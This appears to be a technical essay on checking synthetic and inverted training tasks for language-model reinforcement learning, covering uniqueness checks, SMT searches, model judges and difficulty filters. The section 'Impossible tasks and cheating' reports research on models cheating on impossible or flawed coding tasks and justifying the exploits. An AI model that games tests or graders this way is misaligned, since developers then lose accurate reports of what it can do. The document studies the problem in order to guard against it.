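The generator learned to write valid problems before it learned to make them harder. During the first 50 steps, the solver's success rate on valid problems rose slightly, from 36.2% to 42.0%, but by step 200 it had fallen to 17.6%. Between steps 50 and 200, the share of all the generator's problems that were both valid and hard, meaning that the solver succeeded in at most 30% of its attempts, rose from 27.5% to 58.5%.

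Lai and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter solver on the valid problems. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded on three integration tests:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | R-Zero, best round | VHG, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 28.8% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 51.0% |
| Qualifying problems | 52.5% | 66.5% | 62.8% | 74.6% |
| Textbook and online problems | 43.3% | 60.2% | 52.9% | 67.8% |

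VHG's solver beat R-Zero's on all three tests, and R-Zero's did worse than a solver trained with ordinary GRPO, as one would expect if invalid problems and wrong labels held R-Zero back. However, VHG also started from textbook integrals and examples of how to write problems, and the researchers did not match total compute. In a closer comparison, where ordinary GRPO got the same example data, VHG's solver was still ahead by 5.9 points on average after one round. That lead is smaller than the table suggests but well outside the reported uncertainty.

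No program can check every kind of mathematics problem, so the researchers used language models to check validity for general mathematics. VHG's solver scored 69.0% across eight benchmarks, compared with 67.6% for ordinary GRPO and 66.2% for R-Zero's best round. This advantage is much smaller than the one on integration, though VHG had only one round of training on general mathematics.

One of the general problems illustrates the difference such a checker has to detect. The starting problem gives two facts about a triangle that fix the ratio of its sides a, b and c at 13 : 15 : 14. The generator added the condition a/13 = b/15, which already follows from those facts, so the answer is unchanged. If it had written a/13 = b/14, no triangle would have satisfied all the conditions. The two versions look equally plausible, but a solver would presumably fail the impossible one more often.

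### Integrals with infinitely many answers

VHG's integration problems all have infinitely many answers, yet this causes no trouble. One of them asks for the integral of

(eˣ(2x + 1) − 1) / (2√x).

One answer is √x·(eˣ − 1), and adding any constant gives another. The forward check differentiates the answer, which removes the constant, so it accepts every correct answer. Having more than one correct answer therefore doesn't lower the solver's accuracy or raise the generator's reward.

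A grader that compared answers directly could easily miss that two answers differ only by a constant. For example, sin²(x) and −cos²(x) look unrelated, but they differ by 1, and both are correct integrals of 2·sin(x)·cos(x).

Lample and Charton built integration problems backward, using a program to differentiate each answer, so the problems were automatically valid. VHG's generator writes both the function and its integral, and it got most pairs wrong at first. For integration alone, it would be simpler to let a program calculate the derivative, but VHG's harder version is a useful test of whether a generator can learn to write valid problems from the checker's verdicts. This matters in subjects where no program can build the problem from its answer.

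The problems also became harder partly by becoming longer. Lai and colleagues counted the operations, variables and constants in each valid problem, and the average total rose from 24 to 44 over three rounds. Some of the harder problems may therefore require more careful bookkeeping rather than a new idea. However, the solver trained on them also improved on programming and science tests that contained no integration problems.

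### How a difficulty filter can select for several answers

A validity check doesn't necessarily test for uniqueness. Suppose VHG's generator wrote the inverted bus question with 12 as its reference answer. A checker that tested only whether 12 was correct would accept the pair. If the solver gave each of the four valid answers equally often and the grader accepted only 12, the solver's accuracy would be 25% and the generator's reward would be 0.75. Adding "the smallest possible" would make the question well-posed but could cut the reward to 0. Training would then encourage the generator to leave such words out.

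Other reward rules have the same weakness, because a task with a 25% success rate looks usefully hard. *SPICE* (2025), which generates questions from documents, gives the highest reward when half the solver's attempts succeed. In *π-Play* (2026), a generator for search tasks gets the highest reward when exactly one attempt succeeds. *D²Evo* (2026) gives full reward for any success rate within a target range and, like R-Zero, takes its labels from a majority vote. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) aims for tasks that a solver gets right one, two or three times in eight.

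The effect is easy to calculate for a solver that never makes a mistake on the bus question and picks a valid answer at random. For comparison, the table includes two sound questions, and assumes that wrong answers to them all differ:

| Question | Average reward for failure (1 − accuracy) | R-Zero's average reward | Chance of one to three matches in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the solver always succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0% |
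| Sound, and the solver succeeds half the time | 0.50 | 0.75 | 36% |
| Inverted bus question | 0.75 | 0.80 | 79% |

The bus question does best under all three rules, although the solver has nothing left to learn about the arithmetic. A filter based on these rules could therefore concentrate ill-posed tasks in the training data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inverted tasks resemble the bus question. About 39 of them would have one to three matches in eight. If 100 of the 950 sound tasks also fell in that range, the filter would raise the share of ill-posed tasks from 5% to 28%.

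The problem could get worse as the solver improves. The solver would begin to solve most of the sound tasks more than three times in eight, so they would drop out of the range. The ill-posed tasks would stay, because better arithmetic doesn't help the solver guess which valid number the developer hid. Once only 40 sound tasks remained, about half of the selected tasks would be ill-posed.

These figures depend on the solver spreading its answers evenly. If it answered 12 in 90% of its attempts, the question would look easy and the filter would drop it. Training could also teach the solver which numbers developers tend to hide, with the same result. The size of the effect in practice therefore has to be measured.

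No published experiment appears to have measured how the filter changes the share of tasks with several valid answers. Huang and colleagues link low agreement with ill-posed questions but don't give the share of such questions among those they kept, and the validity rates that Lai and colleagues report for integrals don't show how often answers are unique in other subjects. The nearest evidence comes from checks of questions that models had failed. Zhu and Kang found incomplete answer keys for 9.0% of one such set, while Deb and colleagues found no undetermined blanks in a sample of 50. Neither figure has a counterpart for questions that models had answered correctly. A researcher could measure the filter's effect by finding every valid answer to a sample of tasks and comparing the share with several answers before and after filtering.

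The question is more pressing for Wolf and colleagues' system, which doesn't run the solver on each new task. Running it can take tens of minutes for a software task, so they trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a task would fall in the target range. Training the generator on the probe's predictions raised the share of programming puzzles in the range from 10.1% to 20.0% for a three-billion-parameter solver. These are induction puzzles like Absolute Zero's, so a puzzle could be in the range because its rule is hard to find or because several rules fit the visible examples. The probe learned to predict the success rate, which can be the same in both cases.

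For mathematics problems, Wolf and colleagues also have two other models attempt each problem twice, and use the problem only if all four answers agree. This check would often reject the bus question, because four answers chosen independently and evenly would agree only one time in 64. But if both models took the obvious shortcut and answered 12 each time, the question would pass.

### Solvers that answer unanswerable questions

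Solvers can learn to answer unanswerable questions without training on any defective tasks. The hallucination tax that Shi and colleagues measured came from ordinary RLVR, where every question is supposed to have an answer and declining to answer never earns a reward.

Tests of finished models show a similar pattern. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those that lack information or contain a false assumption. Training for reasoning lowered the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction helped, but did not solve the problem.

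Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, removed necessary information from mathematics questions and measured the length of the replies. Reasoning models wrote far longer replies to these questions than to complete ones, without making useful progress. Models without special training in reasoning wrote much shorter replies and more often pointed out that something was missing. Training other models on the reasoning models' replies gave them the same habit. A developer who trains one model on another's worked answers could therefore pass on the habit without using any ill-posed questions.

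Inverted tasks with several answers could strengthen these habits, since exact-match grading rewards a lucky guess but not a reply that points out that several answers fit. Neither of these studies trained models on such tasks. To measure any added harm, a researcher would have to train one solver on sound inversions and another on a mixture that included ill-posed ones, then compare how well they recognized unanswerable questions.

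A defective task's label probably matters more than its question. Training on Shi and colleagues' altered problems made a model more willing to decline because it was rewarded for saying "I don't know". If the old answers had been kept as labels, the model would have been rewarded for giving those answers instead.

### Impossible tasks and cheating

An impossible task wastes training time, and if the grader has a weakness, it also reinforces cheating, because only a cheat can earn the reward. For example, if seven of a solver's eight attempts at an impossible coding task fail honestly and one passes the tests by cheating, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65. If the task is sound, and four attempts solve it honestly, one passes by cheating and three fail, the cheat and the four honest solutions each get +0.77. The impossible task therefore reinforces cheating more than three times as strongly,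 and it reinforces no honest solutions.

Models cheat on impossible tasks in evaluations. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. The wording of the prompt also strongly affected how often models cheated.

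*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company's models improved somewhat on similar tests between two releases. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0% of cases and the later Claude Mythos Preview in 37.5%. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%. But telling a model not to cheat does not reliably make up for a faulty task. On impossible tasks that required using a graphical interface, the same kind of prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%.

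Models also cheat on tasks that are possible. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that modern agents often cheat, sometimes against explicit instructions. It cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes contained an explicit justification, which suggests that models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that when the evaluation group METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the model broke the rules more than any other public model METR had evaluated. It cheated so often that METR couldn't determine how capable it was.

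These tests show what models do after training, but not which training tasks caused the behavior. There is less evidence about training itself. Cursor reports that it traced cheating and avoidance by its coding model to particular tasks and rewards, though those tasks weren't impossible. An August 2026 study by Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If that result holds for models that learn to cheat on faulty tasks, the damage could extend well beyond mathematics and code.

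OpenAI changed its grading during reinforcement learning to improve GPT-6 Astra's alignment, according to its safety overview for the model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also changed the data for earlier stages of training, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from better grading. The flags cover more than cheating.

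By December 2026, some of the newest models rarely cheated on ordinary tasks. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. According to InternetUA, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places among the 20 models.

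Other developers' models did much worse. Gray Swan also tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026 and reported rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. InternetUA reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates are therefore achievable, but newer models don't automatically have them. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks that an agent is meant to complete, so a low rate doesn't show how the same model would behave if the task had no honest solution.

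## Checks that find tasks without a unique answer

An inverted task with a planted answer has at least one solution, provided that the label and the wording are correct. To screen out tasks with several solutions, a developer has to look for a second one. If a forward check confirms that a second answer fits, the task has no unique answer. A search that finds no second answer proves uniqueness only if it covered every allowed answer, and many checks don't search that widely.

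### Trying other numbers in the original task

The simplest test needs only a program for the forward task. For the bus question, this program calculates how many buses 47 children need for any number of seats per bus. The developer runs it on the numbers next to the planted 12. With 11 seats it returns 5, but with 13 it returns 4, the same as with 12, so 13 is a second answer. The test also catches numbers that the calculation doesn't use. For example, Dana's weekend pay stays at $169 whether the developer enters 8, 9 or 10 hours for Friday.

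Testing only the neighbouring numbers can miss answers further away. A rectangle with a perimeter of 20 metres and an area of 21 square metres has sides of 3 and 7 metres, so a task that asks for the length of one side has two answers. If the expected answer is 3, testing 2 and 4 gives areas of 16 and 24 square metres and misses the second answer, 7.

If there are few allowed answers, the program can try them all. A hundred runs would cover every bus with up to 100 seats. *BeyondBench* (2025), a system that generates reasoning tests, counts a problem as unique if it has exactly one solution. Some of its tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, have only one solution by construction. For others, it looks for further solutions so that it doesn't penalize a model for giving one of them.

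Running a program doesn't show whether the question makes sense. *RePro* (2026), which rewrites benchmark problems, gives the example of a question that asks how many hours are in a week of 8 days. A program returns 192 without an error. The answer is unique but rests on a false premise, which only a check of the text would find.

### Searching with constraints

When there are too many candidates to try one by one, a developer can describe the task as a set of constraints and give them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3. The solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, or proves that none exist.

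In the bus question, four buses are enough and three are not. If s is the number of seats per bus, the constraints are

s is a whole number and s ≥ 1
4s ≥ 47
3s < 47.

The developer first adds s = 12 to confirm that the planted answer fits, then replaces this with s ≠ 12 and asks for another solution. Z3 might return 13, then 14 and 15 as the developer excludes each previous answer. It then reports that no solution is left, which proves that the list is complete. For the question about 47 tickets that cost 564 euros, the constraints 47p = 564 and p ≠ 12 have no solution, so 12 euros is the only answer.

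The result of the check depends on which answers the constraints allow. If 47 children need 8 buses, each bus must have 6 seats. But if the developer forgets to require a whole number, Z3 can return 6.5 as a second answer, and the developer would discard a sound question.

Z3 may also time out or fail to reach a verdict. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Problems whose answer is a function are also hard. *SMT and Functional Equation Solving over the Reals* (2025) describes a method that first finds a family of functions satisfying a competition problem, then tries to prove that no others do. The researchers had to combine several SMT solvers and add intermediate results to help the proofs. They note that unexpected extra solutions are a sign that the specification is ambiguous.

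### Why one answer may not help to find another

The developer already has one valid answer, but a second can still be hard to find. In *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, Yato and Seta (2003) studied the *another solution problem*, which is to find a different solution to a problem when one is already given. They showed that it is NP-complete for three kinds of puzzle, including Number Place (Sudoku). A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) explains that for puzzles of this type, the search remains NP-complete however many solutions are already known.

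These results concern puzzles that can grow without limit. A computer can check an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku for a second solution almost instantly, and most school-level inversions are also small enough to search completely. But planting an answer makes even an enormous puzzle easy to generate, and proving that it has no other solution may take far more computation than generating it.

Egidy, Glaßer and Godau, in *The Complexity of Computing Second Solutions*, mention that a number's first few divisors are trivial to find and the rest are hard. For example, 1 and 8,051 obviously divide 8,051, but knowing this doesn't help to find 83 or 97. In other cases the second solution is easy to get from the first, because a round trip through several towns also works in reverse. Egidy and colleagues prove that the difficulty of finding a second solution is independent of the difficulty of finding a first,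 and that it depends on what counts as a solution. Their proof uses artificial problems, so it doesn't show how hard any particular task is. A developer who asks for a round trip should still decide beforehand whether the reversed route counts as a different answer. If it does, every such task will fail the uniqueness check.

### Translating a question into constraints

Z3's proof applies only to the constraints it is given, and when a task exists only as text, a language model usually has to write them. Suppose the model translates "47 children need 8 buses" as 8s ≥ 47 but omits the condition that 7 buses are too few. Then 7 seats and every larger number also fit, so the developer discards a sound question. If the model instead encodes the original bus question with the shortcut "s is 47 divided by 4, rounded up", Z3 correctly reports that 12 is the only solution, and the defective question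 passes.

In *VCSearch*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce such mistakes by building the constraints gradually. A language model drafts the variables and constraints, and Z3 tests whether the draft has a valid solution. If it doesn't, the system keeps the variables and drops the constraints. The model then takes one variable at a time and revises the constraints that contain it, adding new variables where necessary. Z3 solves the old and new versions, and the model chooses between them. The system rejects the question if the final version has no valid solution.

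The method was tested on about 5,000 faulty problems, made by altering school-level ones. In one original, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. One altered version replaces the $50,000 with "some cost". Another adds a market value that contradicts the 150%.

With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, VCSearch rejected 92.6% of the problems with missing information but only 56.9% of those with contradictions. A simpler method, in which the model writes a Python program, rejected 86.3% and 44.5%. (The paper gives an average of 80.0% instead of 86.3%, but this doesn't match the four scores being averaged.) The problems with missing information have a vague phrase in place of a number. The bus question has no such gap, so its fault is probably harder to notice.

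VCSearch solved 77.8% of sound problems correctly, compared with 61.5% when the model wrote all the constraints at once. Without the initial draft, the system rejected 90.0% of faulty problems but solved only 22.8% of sound ones, because it rejected most of them too. A DeepSeek model also tended to set missing values to a number such as 0, which gives an undetermined problem a definite answer. The researchers acknowledge that the search takes longer than simpler methods and can reject sound problems that are hard to express as constraints.

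### Asking a model to judge the question

A model can also judge the text directly, which avoids the translation but doesn't provide a proof. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, divide this judgement into five stages in a system called MathQ-Verify:

1. Instructions: the text must be a genuine question, without leftover requests such as "please rewrite" and without the answer.
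2. Language: the text must have no errors in spelling, grammar or formatting.
3. Individual conditions: each condition must make mathematical sense on its own. A negative area fails.
4. Consistency: all the conditions must be able to hold together. A whole number can't be both even and one more than an even number.
5. Completeness: the conditions must determine what the question asks for. Nobody can calculate the sum of a polygon's angles without knowing how many sides it has.

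The bus question passes the first four stages and should fail the last, since 47 children and 4 buses don't determine the number of seats.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on 2,147 synthetic questions, of which experts had judged 848 faulty. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, it accepted 1,032 questions, of which 895 were sound. Its *precision*, the share of accepted questions that are sound, was 86.7%. Its *recall*, the share of sound questions that it accepts, was 68.9%, so it discarded almost a third of the sound questions. The five stages let fewer faulty questions through than asking the same model for a single verdict, which gave a precision of 78.0% with about the same recall.

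We can learn little from these figures about questions with several answers. Only 115 of the test questions were faulty because they lacked a necessary condition. Removing the completeness stage from a version that used OpenAI's o4-mini lowered precision by about 1.4 points, while removing the language stage lowered it by 6.4 points. Much of the system's precision therefore came from detecting faults unrelated to uniqueness.

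*MathClean* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,000 questions, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The faults are unclear wording, missing conditions, contradictions and unrealistic situations, such as dividing 64 students into groups of 32.5. None of the 16 language models tested exceeded 77% accuracy. OpenAI's o1 classified as valid a question that gave one angle of a quadrilateral as 30 or 45 degrees, although the side lengths fix it at about 22 degrees. The model correctly identified that the lengths determined the shape but did not calculate the angle.

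Models that are better at solving problems are not always better at checking them. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 questions that reviewers had rejected because of contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. A reply counted as correct only if it diagnosed the fault. GLM-5 did best of 11 models, diagnosing 49.5% of the faults, although it solved only 9.6% of the benchmark's hardest valid problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of those problems but diagnosed 41.4% of the faults.

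More recent models are much better at noticing contradictions. Yang and Wang (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, 2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one sound problem and one physically impossible problem in each pair. The prompts did not warn that a problem could be faulty. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7. But the impossible problems have no solution, so the results don't show how well the same models would notice that a problem has a second solution.

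The reply format also affects how many impossible tasks a model rejects. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 impossible versions between them. All 12 replies pointed out the fault, but in 11 the model answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". A validity checker that read only the status would have accepted all 12. When Yang and Wang offered "flawed" as a status and asked for a reason, three of four models rejected significantly more impossible versions, but three also solved fewer sound ones.

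A developer can ask the model for a second answer instead of relying on its verdict. If the model proposes 13 seats for the bus question, a forward check confirms that the question is defective. If it proposes 16, the check shows that 16 is wrong, and the developer avoids discarding the question over a false alarm.

### Agreement between sampled answers

Some checks have a model answer a question several times and discard the question if the answers differ. But answers can also differ because the question is hard. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that standard measures of a model's uncertainty rise when a question has several valid answers, even if the model knows them all. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model reads the answers and judges whether they differ because the question is unclear or because the first model lacks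 knowledge.

If a forward check is available, the developer can put each different answer back into the original task. If 12, 14 and 15 all lead to 4 buses, the question has several answers. If only one answer passes, the others were mistakes, but the question may still have valid answers that the model never gave.

Agreement among a solver's attempts is weaker evidence of a unique answer than it seems, because the solver may favor one of several valid answers. If it chose evenly among the four valid numbers of seats, eight attempts would all agree less than once in 10,000 times. But if it had a 90% chance of answering 12 each time, all eight attempts would give 12 about 43% of the time, and the developer would see no sign of another answer.

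Asking several models is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. Choosing models from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, those from different companies share errors about as much as those from the same company. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four models it compared, from two companies, got 6 of 46 science questions wrong. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong option with high confidence, though the sample is small. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term *shared-error floor* for the chance that every model settles on the same wrong answer, which voting cannot detect.

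In Shen and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 of the 848 faulty questions, and their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 166. Both models accepted 95 of the same faulty questions, compared with the roughly 27 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Some faults are presumably hard for any model to detect. Requiring five models to agree raised precision to 92.4% but rejected almost half of the sound questions.

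In the bus question, several models may take the same shortcut to 12, which is a correct answer. Their agreement is good evidence that 12 fits, but it doesn't rule out 13.

### Checkers that remember the original problem

A model may also return the planted answer because it has seen the original problem before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it still answered 53.6% of them correctly. When it saw only the first 40%, it answered 41.2% correctly. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, received the fragment "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

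There is strong evidence that the model was answering from memory. When given the first 60% of each problem in LiveMathBench, a newer set, it answered only 2.0% correctly. A Llama model of similar size answered only 2.4% of the MATH-500 fragments correctly.

A fragment like the one above doesn't determine an answer, so a validity checker should reject it. A check that only compared the model's answer with the recorded one would have passed more than half of the 60% fragments. The experiment did not use inverted tasks, but a remembered answer could mislead a checker on those too. If the bus question came from a well-known collection, a model might remember that the buses held 12 children and never consider 13. Changing the numbers in the original problem before inverting it reduces this risk, because remembering the old numbers no longer helps.

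### Changing the numbers or the wording

New numbers can also expose a lucky guess. If the developer hides 9 seats per bus instead of 12, the 47 children need 6 buses, and either 8 or 9 seats per bus fits. Dividing 47 by 6 and rounding up gives 8, which doesn't match the planted 9, so the question fails the check. If the developer hides 13, 14 or 15, the question is identical to the one that hides 12, so a checker that always answers 12 will miss the planted answer.

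A developer can test whether an answer is stable by making small changes to the visible numbers. If a number is rounded, the developer can try both ends of the range it covers. In the earlier savings question, the two ends of "about 1,300 euros" give interest rates of 2.26% and 3.05%, so the question has no single answer to two decimal places.

However, a stable answer isn't necessarily unique. With 46 children instead of 47, the same four bus sizes fit, so a solver that answers 12 both times looks stable even though the other three sizes are also correct. A small change can also remove the answer to a question that has only one. The only two primes that multiply to 8,051 are 83 and 97, but no two primes multiply to 8,052. The original question is still sound because its numbers are exact.

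Rewording the question can reveal vague language. If a model answers 2.66% to one wording of a savings question and 3% to another, the text probably doesn't specify whether the interest is compound or simple. But *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that a paraphrase can remove the ambiguity it was meant to reveal. If the paraphrasing model writes "compound interest" every time, every answer will be 2.66%.

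Different readings can also lead to the same answer. Over a single year, simple and compound interest are equal, so growth from 1,000 to 1,030 euros means a rate of 3% either way. The ambiguity does no harm if the grader sees only the final number, but a developer looking for it by comparing answers would miss it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the possible readings directly, which also avoids the work of solving every version.

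### How many defective tasks get through

This example uses invented rates to show how a checker's mistakes add up. A developer has 1,000 inverted tasks, of which 800 are sound and 200 have four valid answers each. The developer's checker, like Zhao and colleagues', either reports that a task has no unique answer or returns an answer, which a program compares with the planted one.

The checker flags 100 of the 200 defective tasks. For each of the other 100 it picks one of the four valid answers at random, so about 25 match the planted answer and pass. If 90% of the sound tasks also pass, the share of defective tasks in the training data is

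25 / (25 + 720) = 3.4%.

The comparison removes 75 defective tasks here only because the checker's guesses are random. If the checker favours the same numbers as the people or models that wrote the original problems, more of its guesses will match. A second checker helps greatly if its mistakes are independent, but not if it overlooks the same tasks:

| Checkers and their guesses | Defective tasks accepted | Sound tasks accepted | Defective share |
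|---|---|---|---|
| One, guessing at random | 25 | 720 | 3.4% |
| One, matching the planted answer 70% of the time | 70 | 720 | 8.9% |
| One, always matching it | 100 | 720 | 12.2% |
| Two, with independent flags and random guesses | 3 | 648 | 0.5% |
| Two, with independent flags, always matching it | 50 | 648 | 7.2% |
| Two that overlook the same tasks, always matching it | 100 | 648 | 13.4% |

In the last row, the second checker makes the data slightly worse. It catches none of the defective tasks that the first one missed, and it rejects another 72 sound ones.

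Retries can make a checker much less effective. With random guesses, a defective task has a one-in-eight chance of passing. If the developer resubmits rejected tasks for up to ten attempts each, about 74% of the defective tasks will eventually pass, assuming the attempts are independent. Nearly all the sound tasks will pass too, so about 16% of the accepted tasks will be defective.

The result also depends on how many candidates are defective at the start. If 50 of the 1,000 had four valid answers, a single checker guessing at random would leave a defective share of about 0.7%.

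### Which checks to run first

Strict checks can discard most of what a generator writes. *VeriGeo* (2026) generated geometry problems with five models and tested them numerically, analytically and logically. On average, 29.0% passed without repair, but only 2.4% of the weakest model's problems did. The cost per usable task can therefore be high even when the generator is cheap to run.

It therefore makes sense to start with tests that need no language model:

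1. Run the forward program on the planted answer to check the label. Then try its neighbours or, if there are few enough, every allowed answer.
2. If a forward program exists but there are too many answers to try, write the constraints from the program instead of from the text, and search for a second answer with Z3. Set a time limit, and treat a timeout as an open question instead of a pass.
3. Have a model read the text for contradictions, missing conditions and given-away answers. Withhold the planted answer, ask for a second solution, and run a forward check on any that it proposes.
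4. Select tasks by difficulty, then use the expensive checks on those that remain, such as repeated sampling, several models, changed numbers and rewording.
5. Have people examine a random sample of the accepted tasks.

The checks that take the most work come after the difficulty filter because the filter leaves fewer tasks and can raise the share that are defective. In the earlier example, a filter kept 79% of tasks like the bus question but about 11% of sound ones. Of the 25 defective and 720 sound tasks above, it would keep about 20 and 76, so about a fifth of the remaining tasks would be defective. When the generator is also being trained, as in Lai and colleagues' VHG, a validity check has to run before each reward.

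Reviewers of the final sample should look for a second answer to each task instead of only solving it. If they find no defects in 300 tasks, the true defect rate is probably below 1%.

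## Repairing the task or the grading

A developer who finds a second answer to a task can discard the task, but this changes what the solver learns from the rest. Tasks that invert multiplication or addition mostly stay, while those that invert rounding, remainders or absolute values mostly drop out. The solver would still see the question about 47 tickets, but not the one about buses. In most of the remaining tasks, undoing the arithmetic gives the only answer, so the solver gets little practice in noticing when other answers exist.

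### What strict filtering costs

In *BIG-MATH*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) wanted mathematics problems for reinforcement learning that each had a single checkable answer that was hard to guess. They discarded 68% of the 643,374 problems in existing collections, keeping 204,112. Rewriting some of the rejected problems brought the total to 251,122.

About 18% of the original problems were multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess correctly despite faulty reasoning. Another 14% had several parts, and Albalak and colleagues consider it an open question how to score partly correct answers. About 6% asked for proofs, which can take many valid forms and are hard to check quickly when written in ordinary language. These groups overlap, and many other problems were duplicates or had no usable answer, so the 68% figure overstates the share of problems lost by requiring a unique answer.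 The researchers also say they made the filters stricter than necessary.

These filters remove types of question that often have several answers, but none of them checks whether a particular question does. The inverted bus question would pass because it has one part, needs no proof and has a number as its recorded answer.

Rewriting a multiple-choice question as an open-ended one can itself create a question with no unique answer. For example, asking which bus size would mean a school needs 4 buses has one answer when the options are 8, 10, 12 and 16 seats, but 13, 14 and 15 also fit when the options are removed. Albalak and colleagues had a model judge whether each rewritten question made sense without its options. They then kept the question if two models matched the recorded answer at least once in 11 attempts between them and the smaller model did not match it every time. If the models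 chose evenly among the four valid bus sizes, the question would pass this second check about 96% of the time.

### Adding a condition

Rewording the bus question as "What is the smallest number of seats each bus could have?" makes 12 the only answer. As with regularization, the added condition selects one answer from several, so it has to appear in the question and not only in the grader.

Models can usually follow a stated condition even when it leads to an answer they rarely give. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested six open models on puzzles with known solution sets. Each model tended to repeat the same solution. On one kind of puzzle with six solutions, the three main models gave their least common solution in 4–10% of attempts. When added facts ruled out the other five, the models found it at least 95% of the time. The added facts also made the puzzles easier, so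 this doesn't show that the models had considered the rare solution before.

In another experiment, reversing the order in which a puzzle listed its possible values shifted 30 to 52 percentage points of the answers to a different, predicted solution. So if a task states no condition for choosing among solutions, wording that has nothing to do with correctness can determine whether a solver matches the planted answer.

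The developer should find the solution set before choosing a condition, and then recalculate the label. If the hidden number had been 14, asking for the smallest number of seats would have made the label wrong, whereas adding "the number of seats is a multiple of 7" would have kept it correct. A condition can also remove every answer. If the task allows fractions, there is no largest number of seats, because every value below 15⅔ works but 15⅔ itself doesn't.

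Adding a condition can also change the skill that a task trains. Once the task is to find the smallest bus, dividing 47 by 4 and rounding up is the correct method instead of a lucky shortcut. The solver no longer has to consider how large the buses could be.

### Restricting the candidates

The developer could instead specify in the question that the bus company has only buses with 8, 12, 16 or 20 seats, and then run four forward checks to confirm that 12 is the only answer. Multiple-choice options limit the possible answers in the same way, and they also work for text that no program can check.

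Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, made more than 700,000 multiple-choice training tasks from textbooks, forum discussions and other sources, including proofs of the kind that Albalak and colleagues discarded. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 remove several consecutive reasoning steps from a text and write at least ten incorrect alternatives. The solver sees the text with a gap and nine options, and earns a reward for choosing the original passage.

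Having the solver choose from several options avoids a grading problem, because a missing passage could be worded in many ways. Lu and colleagues also tried having the solver write the passage and a model judge it. In that setup, one small solver failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it solved the whole problem instead of filling the gap. With three options, most tasks were too easy because the solver could eliminate the flawed options. With nine, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for more than 70% of the tasks.

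The new tasks helped models that had stopped improving on older data. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 71.7% on six mathematics benchmarks after 333 training steps. Another 156 steps on the same data lowered this to 70.4%, while 270 steps with the new tasks added raised it to 73.8%. The two runs differ in length as well as data, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiple-choice format. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, the average over three tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%, but more than three quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test.

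The method depends on every distractor being wrong. Lu and colleagues instruct GPT-5 to write incorrect distractors but report no separate check that they are incorrect. For noisy web text, they remove tasks that the solver always gets right, but this wouldn't catch a distractor that is also a correct answer.

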